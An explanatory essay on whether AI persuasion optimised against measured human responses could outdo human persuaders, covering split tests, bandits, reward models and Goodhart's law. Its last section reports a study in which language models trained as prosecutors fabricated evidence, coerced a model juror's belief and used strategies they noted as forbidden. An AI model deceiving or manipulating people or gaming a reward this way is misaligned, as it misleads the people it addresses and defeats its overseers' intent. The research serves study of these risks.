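# AI persuasion optimised on measured human responses: how it could surpass human persuaders, and the evidence so far

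## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI persuasion optimised on measured human responses means producing many messages, recording how people react to each one, and keeping the ones that get the desired reaction. Social media feeds, advertising systems and some language models already work this way. Such a system needs no theory of why a message works, only a record that it did. Some people who write about AI risk therefore worry that it might find ways of influencing people that nobody would have designed, and might in time outdo the best human persuaders.

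One tweet, for example, advised people whose social media had become hell to remember the law of "Social Media Manifestation", which is that "you manifest what you pay attention to". If they clicked on the interesting ideas and ignored the angry mutterings, their feed would improve. The advice is friendly and quite possibly sincere. But trevor (2023), in *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that readers also take away the ideas that feeds harmlessly match what users like, that the user was in control all along, and that people who distrust social media simply failed to use the controls. These ideas weaken criticism of the feed. If the feed promotes whatever brings users back, and people who see this tweet return slightly more often, the feed will show it to more people, even if nobody at the company intended that.

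According to trevor, none of this requires modern AI, because an algorithm from the late 2000s could detect that people who see the tweet visit more often, or that the tweet works unusually well on people who normally resist the habit, such as psychology researchers. The goal of more frequent visits, at least, is used in practice. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and Xie, 2023) describes a recommender running in the live product of the Chinese company Kuaishou, which trains on the time between sessions to make users reopen the app sooner.

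From here trevor goes much further, claiming that current systems already tend towards manipulation strategies that are "bizarrely insightful in counterintuitive ways" and "randomly become superhuman". The reasoning, given in an earlier post, *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* (2023), is that trying many things and seeing what works can find new strategies as well as improve old ones. The "clown attack", trevor's main candidate for a new strategy, makes low-status people the visible advocates of an idea so that everyone else will avoid thinking about it.

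The evidence is thin. Trevor analyses one tweet closely but doesn't measure its effect on anyone, and the rest is hypothetical. In one invented case, attackers tune a feed to reduce people's motivation to work on AI safety, and the highest-scoring posts also make readers nihilistic. In another, an American agency's algorithm finds that anti-Putin posts reduce Ukrainian draft dodging more than pro-Ukrainian posts do, and Russia interprets the result as a campaign for regime change. These cases illustrate reasonably well how optimising a single metric can have side effects, but they are not evidence that it does. A person also thought up the clown attack and spotted the tweet's hidden use without running an optimiser, which makes both awkward examples of things people can't foresee. In the earlier post, Trevor concedes the central gap, which is that nobody can know what such an algorithm would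 discover without running it, and only large technology companies and intelligence agencies have the data to do so.

Trevor does, however, give a 95% probability that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies have used similar automated strategies to steer thinking about the Ukraine war or Covid. In the comments, trevor adds that the model is false if leaks reveal nothing beyond the crude censorship described in the Twitter Files (internal company documents that journalists published from late 2022). That test is useful, but the prediction is mostly about who used such systems, and a government could run one for years with little effect.

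### The optimisation loop

Feeds, ad systems and trained language models share a skeleton:

1. Produce several variants of a message. People can write them, or a language model can.
2. Show the variants to different people.
3. Record a response to each.
4. Drop the variants that score badly and show more of those that score well.
5. Make new variants from the winners and repeat.

The *measured response* is whatever the system records in step 3, such as a click, time spent, a rating, a stated belief or a donation. An *optimiser* is any procedure that changes content to raise the measured response. The term includes a marketer testing two subject lines as well as a neural network.

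That marketer would run a split test, also called an A/B test, showing version A to one random group and version B to another, and keep the version that scored better. Trevor's late-2000s algorithm detects only that people who saw the tweet came back more, which could be because keen users see more tweets of every sort. Random assignment rules out that explanation.

A split test keeps sending traffic to the worse option until the test ends. A *bandit algorithm* shifts traffic towards the better options as results arrive, while still testing the rest. One common rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from each option's range of plausible click rates and shows the option with the highest draw. Suppose two headlines have had 100 views each, with 5 clicks for one and 8 for the other, which is too little data to tell which is better. The 8-click headline will have the higher draw roughly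 four times in five, so it gets about four fifths of the next views. The other headline gets the rest, so later results can still show that it is better.

Both methods need live people for every variant, which gets expensive once a language model can write thousands of them. A *reward model* is a way round this: a model trained on past reactions to predict how well a new message will score. It usually learns from pairs of texts in which one beat the other in the same past test, and it gives each text a score $s$ such that

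$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The easiest way to use such a model is *best-of-n selection*, which is generating n candidate messages and sending the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes text, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Meta using click rates from old ads that differed only in their wording. Training maximised the reward score minus penalties for drifting from the original model and for length. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long. In a ten-week trial across about 35,000 advertisers,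 those given the new model got click rates 6.7% higher than those given a model that had only learned to imitate curated ads.

Deployed systems combine these methods. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta, used for a promotional email to 5.1 million people. A language model reworked human-written versions, a reward model trained on the advertiser's past tests ranked the results, and the language model used the ranking to write new versions. A bandit algorithm then tested 40 of the machine-refined emails against 10 human-written ones. People opened the best machine-refined email 45.1% more often than the best human-written one. The reward model had ranked the winning email only 19th. Its top-ranked email, which best-of-n selection alone would have sent, came 43rd out of 50 in the test.

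A reward model also lets an optimiser raise the *predicted* response without raising the real one. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at Baidu, the Chinese search company, to rewrite headlines for a feed with about 100 million daily users. The full system raised clicks by 2.57%. In an offline comparison without the check that a headline agrees with its article, the predicted-click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, the factual consistency score fell from 80.17 to 47.32, and the headlines turned into clickbait and invention. Because the clicks in that comparison were predicted, it shows a weakness in the reward model but not how real users would have responded to those headlines.

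### What the score leaves out

*Persuasion* means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by process. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them, while manipulation bypasses that weighing, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study classes deception as a special case of manipulation, and nudging, which rearranges how choices appear, as something separate. *Steering* is a wider term for moving people's thinking or behaviour towards a chosen target by any means, including the order in which things appear. It covers feeds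 that only pick and order other people's posts, which are closer to nudges than to arguments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Training treats a good argument and an equally effective lie differently only if the score does. *Outcome-only training* rewards a result, such as a shift in belief, however the system obtained it, so both earn the same reward. The amount of manipulation also doesn't reliably predict success. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. On public policy questions, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues, mostly appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on out-groups, in 30.3% of its replies. With the same kind of covert goal but no such instructions, it used them in 8.8%. Both versions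 moved beliefs more than static information cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance and health, the explicit instructions did help on some measures of belief.

The choice of response matters at least as much. Advertisers mostly want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clean signal. Lee and colleagues report engagement, such as email opens, but not purchases, and neither study measured what people came to believe.

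A message that changes people's attitudes may not change their behaviour to the same degree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss political causes with 14,779 British adults and then offered them a real petition to sign. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points (pp; on a 0 to 100 attitude scale, 5 pp is a move from 50 to 55). But the versions of the AI that most improved opinions of the petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies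 for getting signatures. Correlations based on so few points are imprecise, and the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 pp on signing, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest link. Still, an optimiser trained on stated beliefs could settle on quite different messages from one trained on signatures, and success at changing beliefs is poor evidence of success at getting signatures, or the reverse.

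### How good is superhuman?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published a rough yardstick. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sorts persuasive ability into four tiers:

- the median human;
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating;
- the human peak, for which the examples include Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk;
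- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than all of these in several important dimensions.

Linch defines persuasion very broadly, including mass persuasion, relationship-building, capturing attention and even founding new ideologies, and guesses that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional. Most experiments test something far narrower, such as one conversation or one email. For those, it makes more sense to define *superhuman persuasion* as being clearly better than the best human persuaders at a stated task. A system might well reach that level at writing subject lines but be very bad at diplomacy.

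The tiers also show how easy it is to set the bar too low. Meta's winning email was opened more often than the best of ten human ones. But the machine had forty entries to the humans' ten, and the best of a bigger batch tends to be better even when the writers are equally good. The machine also started from the human drafts, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that the best copywriters alive wrote those drafts.

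### Three claims in one

Trevor's sentence about bizarre insight and superhuman results runs together three claims that need separate tests.

One claim is that optimisation finds effective strategies at all. Testing it takes a randomised comparison of optimised and ordinary messages, using a response that matters to someone. Optimisation does not guarantee a gain. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) sent 54 people daily messages encouraging physical activity for four weeks. Recipients found the messages no more helpful when a bandit algorithm chose the motivational technique than when a language model worked unaided. With 54 people across five approaches, the study could have missed a small benefit.

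Another is that people would not have foreseen the strategies. A *counterintuitive strategy* is an effective one that informed people did not predict, or would have ranked low beforehand. Almost any successful strategy looks obvious afterwards. For example, trevor's reading makes the tweet's usefulness to the platform look obvious within a paragraph. So the test needs forecasts from informed people, recorded before the results come in.

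Testing the claim that the results exceed human skill requires a comparison with strong human persuaders at the same task, with comparable time and ideally the same chance to experiment. An optimiser could pass this test using familiar methods, for instance by finding that short subject lines do well, as any copywriter could have guessed, and then getting the length exactly right. It could also find a technique that no psychologist would have predicted, but gain only half a percent from it and still do worse than a competent salesperson.

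## Why searching over measured responses could outdo human judgement

The simplest argument that an optimiser could beat a skilled persuader is statistical. If messages differ in how well they work, the best of a large batch will usually be much better than an average one. An optimiser can take advantage of this with only rough estimates of how well each message works, even without an explanation of why.

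### What selection gains

Suppose a system produces $n$ candidate messages whose true effects vary with standard deviation $s$. Nobody can see the true effects. The system sees only a score for each message, and the scores correlate $r$ with the true effects, so $r$ is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a message that scores $z$ standard deviations above the average is, on average, better than a typical message by $r \times s \times z$. The highest of $n$ scores will lie about $E(n)$ standard deviations up, where $E(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. So sending the top scorer instead of a random message gains about

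$$r \times s \times E(n)$$

$E(n)$ is 1.63 for 12 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

Political advertising gives some idea of $s$. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 video ads that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Respondents saw either an ad or an unrelated public service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. In the 2020 presidential race, the average ad moved that rating by 0.85 points out of 100, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.34. Using a perfect test to pick the best of 12 such ads would therefore gain 0.55 points over the average ad. Picking from 100 would gain 0.85, doubling the average effect, and picking from 10,000 would gain 1.3. Ads in the 2018 races varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points (the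 article gave 1.5, corrected in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*).

Each additional candidate adds less to the gain than the one before. Doubling the gain from 12 candidates takes about a thousand candidates, and doubling the gain from 100 takes more than two million. Doubling $r$ also doubles the gain, if $r$ is low enough to double.

Gains from optimising against a reward model flatten in the same way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true quality is normally distributed, the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Under their bound, a million comparisons support a gain of at most 5.4 standard deviations, whatever method is used. To test the shape of the curve, they used a large reward model in place of human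 judges, trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, and used those to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For the smallest model, the predicted curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. No people took part, so the experiment supports the mathematics of selection but doesn't show how much real messages vary in persuasiveness.

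The bound also assumes that each candidate's quality is independent of the others'. Variants of a successful candidate tend to share its strengths, so repeated rounds of selection could exceed the bound, with each round starting from a higher average. Animal and plant breeders use the same formula to predict one generation's progress. Over many generations, they have produced crops and livestock well outside the original range, but nobody knows whether persuasive language can be improved that much.

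The quality of measurement matters as much as the quantity. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing an ad at $2.50 per respondent, so $250,000 buys 100,000 answers. If the ads' true effects have a standard deviation $s$ of 1 point, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 27 points on the 100-point scale, then testing each ad on $m$ people gives a correlation between measured and true effects of $r = s / \sqrt{s^2 + 27^2/m}$. Testing more ads on the same budget leaves fewer people per ad, which makes each score noisier.

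| Ads tested | People per ad | $r$ | True gain of the winner (points) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8,333 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.35 | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 33 |

When people are split equally among the ads, testing 100 ads does better than testing 12, but testing 10,000 does much worse than either. A bandit algorithm would improve on equal splits by moving people away from clearly weak ads early.

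Suppose a copywriter drafts 12 ads and picks a favourite, and the copywriter's opinion correlates 0.2 with how well the ads work. The favourite would be expected to beat the average draft by 0.33 points. The 100-ad test gains 1.9 points, so a machine's ads could be 1.5 points worse on average than the copywriter's and its winner would still come out ahead. But if the copywriter tested the 12 drafts with the same survey budget, the gain would be 1.6 points and the machine's lead would shrink to about a third of a point. In this example, most of the advantage comes from the test, which people can also run.

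### What a measurement costs

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a standard rule for the size of a split test. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

$$\frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between individuals and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

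For clicks, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the click rate. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% takes 16 × 0.0201 / 0.001², or about 320,000 people per group. Detecting a 1-point shift in an attitude with a standard deviation of 27 takes 16 × 27², or about 11,700 per group.

The attitude test needs far fewer people but is far more expensive. A feed with 100 million daily users, such as Baidu's, could run about 150 of the click tests in one day without using anyone twice, and would record the results as part of its normal operation. The same number of attitude tests would require surveying 3.5 million people, which would cost nearly $9 million. Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by also asking about the attitude beforehand, but they would still have to survey about 2,200 people per group if the two answers correlated at 0.9.

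Shops and platforms record purchases automatically, but the data are very noisy. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) covers 25 large field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, and individual sales commonly had a standard deviation ten times their mean. With that much noise, detecting a 5% rise in sales takes 640,000 people per group, and detecting a 1% rise takes 16 million.

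An organisation that optimises what it can measure cheaply will get good at attracting attention long before it gets good at changing beliefs. If its messages change beliefs, that will often be a side effect of raising another metric.

Measuring belief can still be worthwhile for anyone who can use the result on a large scale. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a typical Senate campaign does best by spending 10 to 13% of its media budget on testing ads. Testing then wins about 1,600 extra votes for a campaign with $1 million and about 15,200 for one with $5 million, which can afford to test more and show the winning ad to more people. The simulations assume that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and the real campaign. The researchers know of no test of this assumption.

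### Where superhuman results could come from

An optimiser can search more widely than any person. Hewitt and colleagues assume that producing one video ad costs $15,000, which keeps the number of candidates small, whereas a language model can write another paragraph for almost nothing. People are also bad at judging which ideas are worth testing. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's platform improved what they were meant to improve. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on such experiments, describes a simple change to Bing's ads that went untested for months, then raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

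That change also shows a weakness of the formula, which assumes a normal distribution, where such outliers almost never happen. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) uses a more general model, in which a firm has a pool of untested ideas, too few users to test them all thoroughly, and past experiments that show how the effects of ideas are distributed. If the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that a few ideas are far better than the rest, testing many ideas on a small number of users each works better than the formula suggests, because even a small test will detect an idea that good.

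Novel ideas are easier to find than ideas with very large effects. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses and checks them against data. Five experts gave 25 ratings of its hypotheses and called them novel in 88% of cases. One hypothesis was that centred web forms with a soft shadow get 3.8 times as many conversions. That figure is suspect because Kohavi and colleagues, who have together reviewed thousands of website experiments, rarely see improvements above two or three percent.

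Large tests can also find effects too small for anyone to notice. A copywriter whose click rate rises from 2.0% to 2.1% won't notice the change, and may draw the wrong conclusion from a week when clicks happened to be high. Microsoft now runs 100,000 such tests a year. Kohavi and colleagues cite 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results that together raised bookings per visitor by 6% over a year and a half. Successful experiments added 0.3% each on average, so about twenty of them produced the whole gain. Small gains like these can add up to more than an experienced designer would achieve by eye, even if no single change is clever.

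Planning over a sequence of exposures is a more speculative source of advantage. *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (Ni, Shen and Tang, 2023) studies Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what evidence to produce and a rational receiver draws the correct conclusions from it. If the sender can only run certain experiments, a series in which each step depends on the earlier results can achieve more than any single experiment, even with a rational receiver. In some cases it achieves as much as a sender with no such limits could.

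An optimiser could learn such plans if its reward came at the end of the sequence, because a message with no visible effect of its own would still get credit for making a later one work. But ten messages can form 30,240 ordered sequences of five, and measuring each to the 1-point standard would take more than 350 million people. The optimiser would therefore have to estimate the effects of most sequences from the few it had tried.

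AI also has an advantage in volume and speed. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), an essay that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that existing persuasion is limited mainly by personal time. Friends and partners probably change people's views more than advertising does, but no campaign can give every voter that much personal attention. An AI system can hold millions of conversations at once, so it could outdo any human organisation at changing a whole population's views even if it were no better than a competent canvasser in each conversation. Trials comparing AI with human persuaders suggest that the quantity of argument also helps within a single conversation.

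Optimisation can exploit small effects and volume using only familiar material. If it finds strategies that nobody foresaw, they are more likely to come from wide search or from sequences, where people have explored least.

### A method without a reason

An optimiser returns a message and a score but no explanation, and people may not be able to supply a good one afterwards.

Hewitt and colleagues tried to predict which campaign ads would work best. Research assistants rated the 617 ads on features that academics or campaign consultants think important, such as tone, messenger, emotion and the use of facts. There were 39 opportunities for a feature to predict success consistently across different sets of elections, and this happened only once. "Pushier" ads did better in both sets from 2020, but only at making people like the candidate, not at winning their votes. According to the errata,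 the main hypotheses together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice. The ads did differ in their effects, but the available theories mostly couldn't predict which would do best. Features that nobody rated might be better predictors.

A campaign can use the message that tests best without knowing why it works, but then it can't tell in advance whether the message will work at the next election or on another audience. Hewitt and colleagues found that what worked changed from one election to the next. A speechwriter can say why they think a line works, though they may be wrong. To find out why an optimiser's message works, someone has to study it and run further experiments, changing one thing at a time.

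### When the score and the effect come apart

The harder a system selects on a score, the more it also selects for errors in the score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The mildest form, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls *regressional* Goodhart and compares to choosing basketball players by height alone, requires only noise in the measurements. A top-scoring message is usually both good and lucky, and the luck disappears on a retest. In the budget table, the winner of 1,000 ads appears to gain 9.3 points but really gains 1.1. In general, a share $r^2$ of the apparent gain is real, so with a correlation of 0.35, about an eighth is real. Experimenters call this the winner's curse. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), it matters especially to someone who tests many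 interventions at once, picks the best, and has to know whether its benefit will cover its cost.

Small tests can greatly overstate an effect. One published test, with 919 visits, found that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55% compared with square ones. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each, and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. An optimiser that learned from thousands of tests as small as the original would select many changes that have little or no effect.

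Noise of this kind shrinks the gain without reversing it, and testing the winner again on new people gives an unbiased estimate of its effect. A worse problem is what *Embedded Agency* calls *extremal* Goodhart, where optimisation pushes past the range in which the score and the goal went together. A reward model trained on ordinary ads has little basis for scoring very strange ones, and a hard enough search will find the strange ones it overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one reward model's score as the true score and optimised against weaker imitations of that model. The true score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued. Baidu's headlines, which gained predicted clicks but became less faithful to the facts, look like the same failure.

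Whether harder selection stops helping or does harm depends largely on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the true goal plus an error, and examine the options with the very highest $M$. If goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between goal and measure fades very slowly, and selecting harder still helps a little. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, the highest scores come mostly from error, and the correlation can turn negative, in which case a higher score tends to mean a worse result.

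They estimate that, if the errors are heavy-tailed, safely selecting the top 1% by score requires a correlation of 0.99995 between the score and the true value. Picking the best of 100 messages is about that selective, and no measure of persuasion is nearly that accurate. This is a worst-case estimate, though, and nobody has shown that the errors of persuasion reward models are that heavy-tailed.

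The outcome also depends on how the size of the error relates to the quality of the option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume the two are unrelated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and works through a case in which the worst options have the largest errors. Optimising the measure then drives the true goal towards zero, however fast the tail of the error falls off. Something similar could happen in persuasion if a reward model most overrates the texts that real readers would find off-putting, because nobody had ever sent such texts and its training data therefore contained none.

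A bizarre message with a very high predicted score may reveal a strategy that works, but an error in the reward model could produce the same score. The only way to find out is to run a new test on people, as Meta did with the email that its reward model scored highest.

Live testing can't fix a badly chosen response, however. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that making a search engine worse forces people to search more often, so the number of searches rises while users start looking for an alternative. A company that judged the change by that number would count the searches accurately but mistake the rise for an improvement. Raising the measured response can also harm the real goal when the system changes its audience. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find this even in a simple simulation of a recommender whose suggestions gradually alter a user's preferences. A test on past data would miss the harm because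 those data come from users the system hadn't yet changed.

### Objections from evolution

Barnes takes the risk seriously but also gives the best-known reason to doubt it. Humans have long gained by manipulating each other at the victim's expense, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted party to change what someone does. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier similarly argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe and what they know about the speaker, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

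The historical record fits this objection fairly well. Barnes notes that political canvassing has small effects if any, that only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and that MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, achieved little. In the formula, the objection amounts to a small $s$. For short political ads, $s$ is only 0.34 points, so even a perfect choice from 10,000 ads adds just 1.3 points. That is far from mind control, though it could decide a close election if the effect held outside the survey.

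The argument covers only short contact with parties people don't trust, though. Barnes thinks long contact with a trusted party could be quite different, perhaps comparable to having a charismatic and opinionated spouse. Barnes gave a 15% chance that AI could persuade half of the people it talked with to trust it above other sources for the next few days, even after they were warned that it might lie, and a 30% chance that an AI companion could form a bond with someone over months and then influence their opinions. Both estimates were for this happening at least a year before AI is capable of long-range strategic planning, and Barnes called the numbers "very made-up".

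People are also likely to be more vigilant when a mistake would do them more harm. They have good reason to be careful about whom they give money to, and much less reason to be careful about which video they watch next. So the evolutionary argument is strongest for important beliefs and actions, and weakest for attention, which is also by far the easiest response to optimise. Evolution also didn't prepare anyone for a persuader that runs randomised tests on millions of people. Natural selection shaped appetite too, but food companies still found products that people overeat.

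Another version of the objection is that the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit, because humans evolved to persuade each other but not to do advanced mathematics. AI would then have less room to beat them than it had in mathematics. Audiences also adapt to methods of persuasion, which makes those methods less effective over time.

This is a reasonable guess about face-to-face charm, but it is less convincing for tasks our ancestors never practised, such as writing one email to five million strangers. Individual experience is also limited. Someone who has twenty conversations a day for fifty years has 365,000 in total, with no control group to show which methods worked. Great human persuaders tend to succeed with some people and fail with others. A system that could imitate several of them and choose the right one for each listener might persuade more people across a whole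 population than any of them, even if it beat none of them with the audience that suited them best. Audiences adapt, which limits how far gains can build up but favours whoever can find new methods fastest.

### The missing training signal

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing proofs or programs. Some sceptics argue that persuasion has no such check, and that reach on social media is no substitute for one, so developers have nothing to train on.

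If this means that no signal exists, it is wrong. Barnes suggests getting one from split tests of ads, or by paying people $20 an hour to talk with an AI and then report their opinions. At that rate, $100 million buys about 30 million ten-minute conversations, roughly eighty times as many as the lifelong talker had. That is enough to try about 2,500 strategies on 11,700 people each. Researchers have since trained models on measured changes of belief for much less than $100 million.

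The objection is right that the signals that are cheapest to collect are poor ones. Barnes concedes that an opinion given straight after a conversation is short-term and may not be what the person really believes. The British petition experiments also give reason to doubt that it predicts action. Developers can survey people again later, but this costs far more. If a third of a 1-point effect is left after a month, detecting it takes nine times as many people as the full effect would, or about 105,000 per group, before allowing for those who don't reply. A company whose customers talk to its AI every day could gather such data much more cheaply, because it would hear their opinions anyway.

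## What systems learn when trained against simulated audiences

Measuring people's beliefs is expensive, so researchers often train persuaders on a *simulated audience*, a language model that stands in for people. It responds in seconds, costs little and can be used repeatedly. Researchers can also save every message and see which strategies become more common during training. However, strategies that persuade the model may not work on people.

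### A prosecutor and a model juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had already split the trial records into separate items of evidence and turned each trial into a game. The prosecutor model sees all the evidence, and the juror model sees only what the prosecutor presents. Any item the prosecutor adds to this evidence is a fabrication, so lies are much easier to count than in an open debate.

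Each game lasts three turns, and after each turn the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor is instructed to be honest, but the reward includes nothing for honesty, so this is outcome-only training. The model plays the same case several times, and training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely.

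Wei and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors, and used a larger Qwen model as the juror. They trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases for 100 steps and tested them on another 100 cases. A neutral juror started at 50%, while a stubborn one started at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof.

The average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. The 4B model used false information in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

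In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B model, acting as prosecutor, began mostly with real evidence, which brought the juror to 45%. The juror objected that there was no confession or eyewitness to the theft. In the next turn, the model produced a confession in one defendant's handwriting and surveillance video from a pub showing both men at 8:17 p.m. Neither was in the evidence, and pubs of that period had no surveillance cameras.

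The juror had good reason to believe the prosecutor, though. It was told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that anything the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer. A rational juror in that position would convict on a handwritten confession. So the experiment shows that a system trained this way will exploit an audience that can't check what it hears, but we can infer little from the 0.86 about audiences that can.

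The models also fabricated more on tasks they had never trained on. Wei and colleagues had them play a nutritionist advising a patient and a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house. The 8B model's fabrications more than doubled in these settings too.

### Which strategies earned reward

To find out which persuasion strategies the reward encouraged, Wei and colleagues used a list of 42, calling 31 aligned and 11 misaligned. The misaligned ones distort the facts or coerce the listener. The aligned list is fairly lenient, since it includes time pressure and appeals to guilt and fear. Another model labelled the strategies the prosecutor used in each game.

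They then compared strategy use with the juror's final belief across 8,800 games. Some cases are easier to win than others and some prompts produce better prosecutors, which would make a simple correlation misleading. So they subtracted the average for each case and for each combination of model and prompt, and correlated what was left. A positive result means that games with the strategy ended with higher belief in guilt than expected for that case and prosecutor.

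Misrepresenting real evidence, inventing evidence and "belief coercion" were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations, and their use also grew most during training. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point) also had positive correlations. The system could therefore earn reward through honest or dishonest strategies, and training could reinforce whichever were easiest to find. These correlations don't establish causation, because a prosecutor that invents evidence may also be doing other things that help.

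Belief coercion means telling the juror what to conclude, sometimes as a number. In the case of the sailor's clothes, the prosecutor said that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90%. This tactic could easily work mainly on language models, because the juror's next task was to write down a probability and the prosecutor had just supplied one. A human juror might find it odd or even insulting.

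### Lies and mistakes

A model that makes a fabricated claim could be lying, or it could have lost track of what was in the evidence. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from before, during and after training, and asked the prosecutor models whether each one was true. They asked once with only the case and the evidence provided, and once at the point in the trial just before the claim had appeared.

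The models recognised some of the fabricated claims as false, which points to deception, and accepted others as true. They accepted more when asked in the middle of the trial. Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, but when given the same set of claims, models from later in training accepted more of them. Training had apparently made the fabrications more blatant and the models worse at recognising them. The test used only false claims, however, so part of the decline could come from a growing tendency to answer "true" to everything.

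Wei and colleagues tested whether models that could recognise their own fabrications would make fewer of them, by adding a second training objective for detecting fabricated evidence. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabricated evidence but used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

### What reduced the misconduct

Listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced their use by 6% for the 4B model and 14% for the 8B model before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning first on examples without these strategies, some written by the stronger model GPT-5.4-mini, reduced their use further. Most of the reduction disappeared once training for belief shift began. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden, then used it anyway.

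Wei and colleagues got better results by changing the reward, subtracting 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a game. The maximum gain was 0.9, so three such strategies would cancel out a perfect result. Over 200 steps, misaligned strategies fell by 57% for the 4B model and 55% for the 8B model, while belief shift rose by only 27% and 26%. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples gave a better trade-off, with misaligned strategies down 72% and 61% and belief shift up 31% and 49%.

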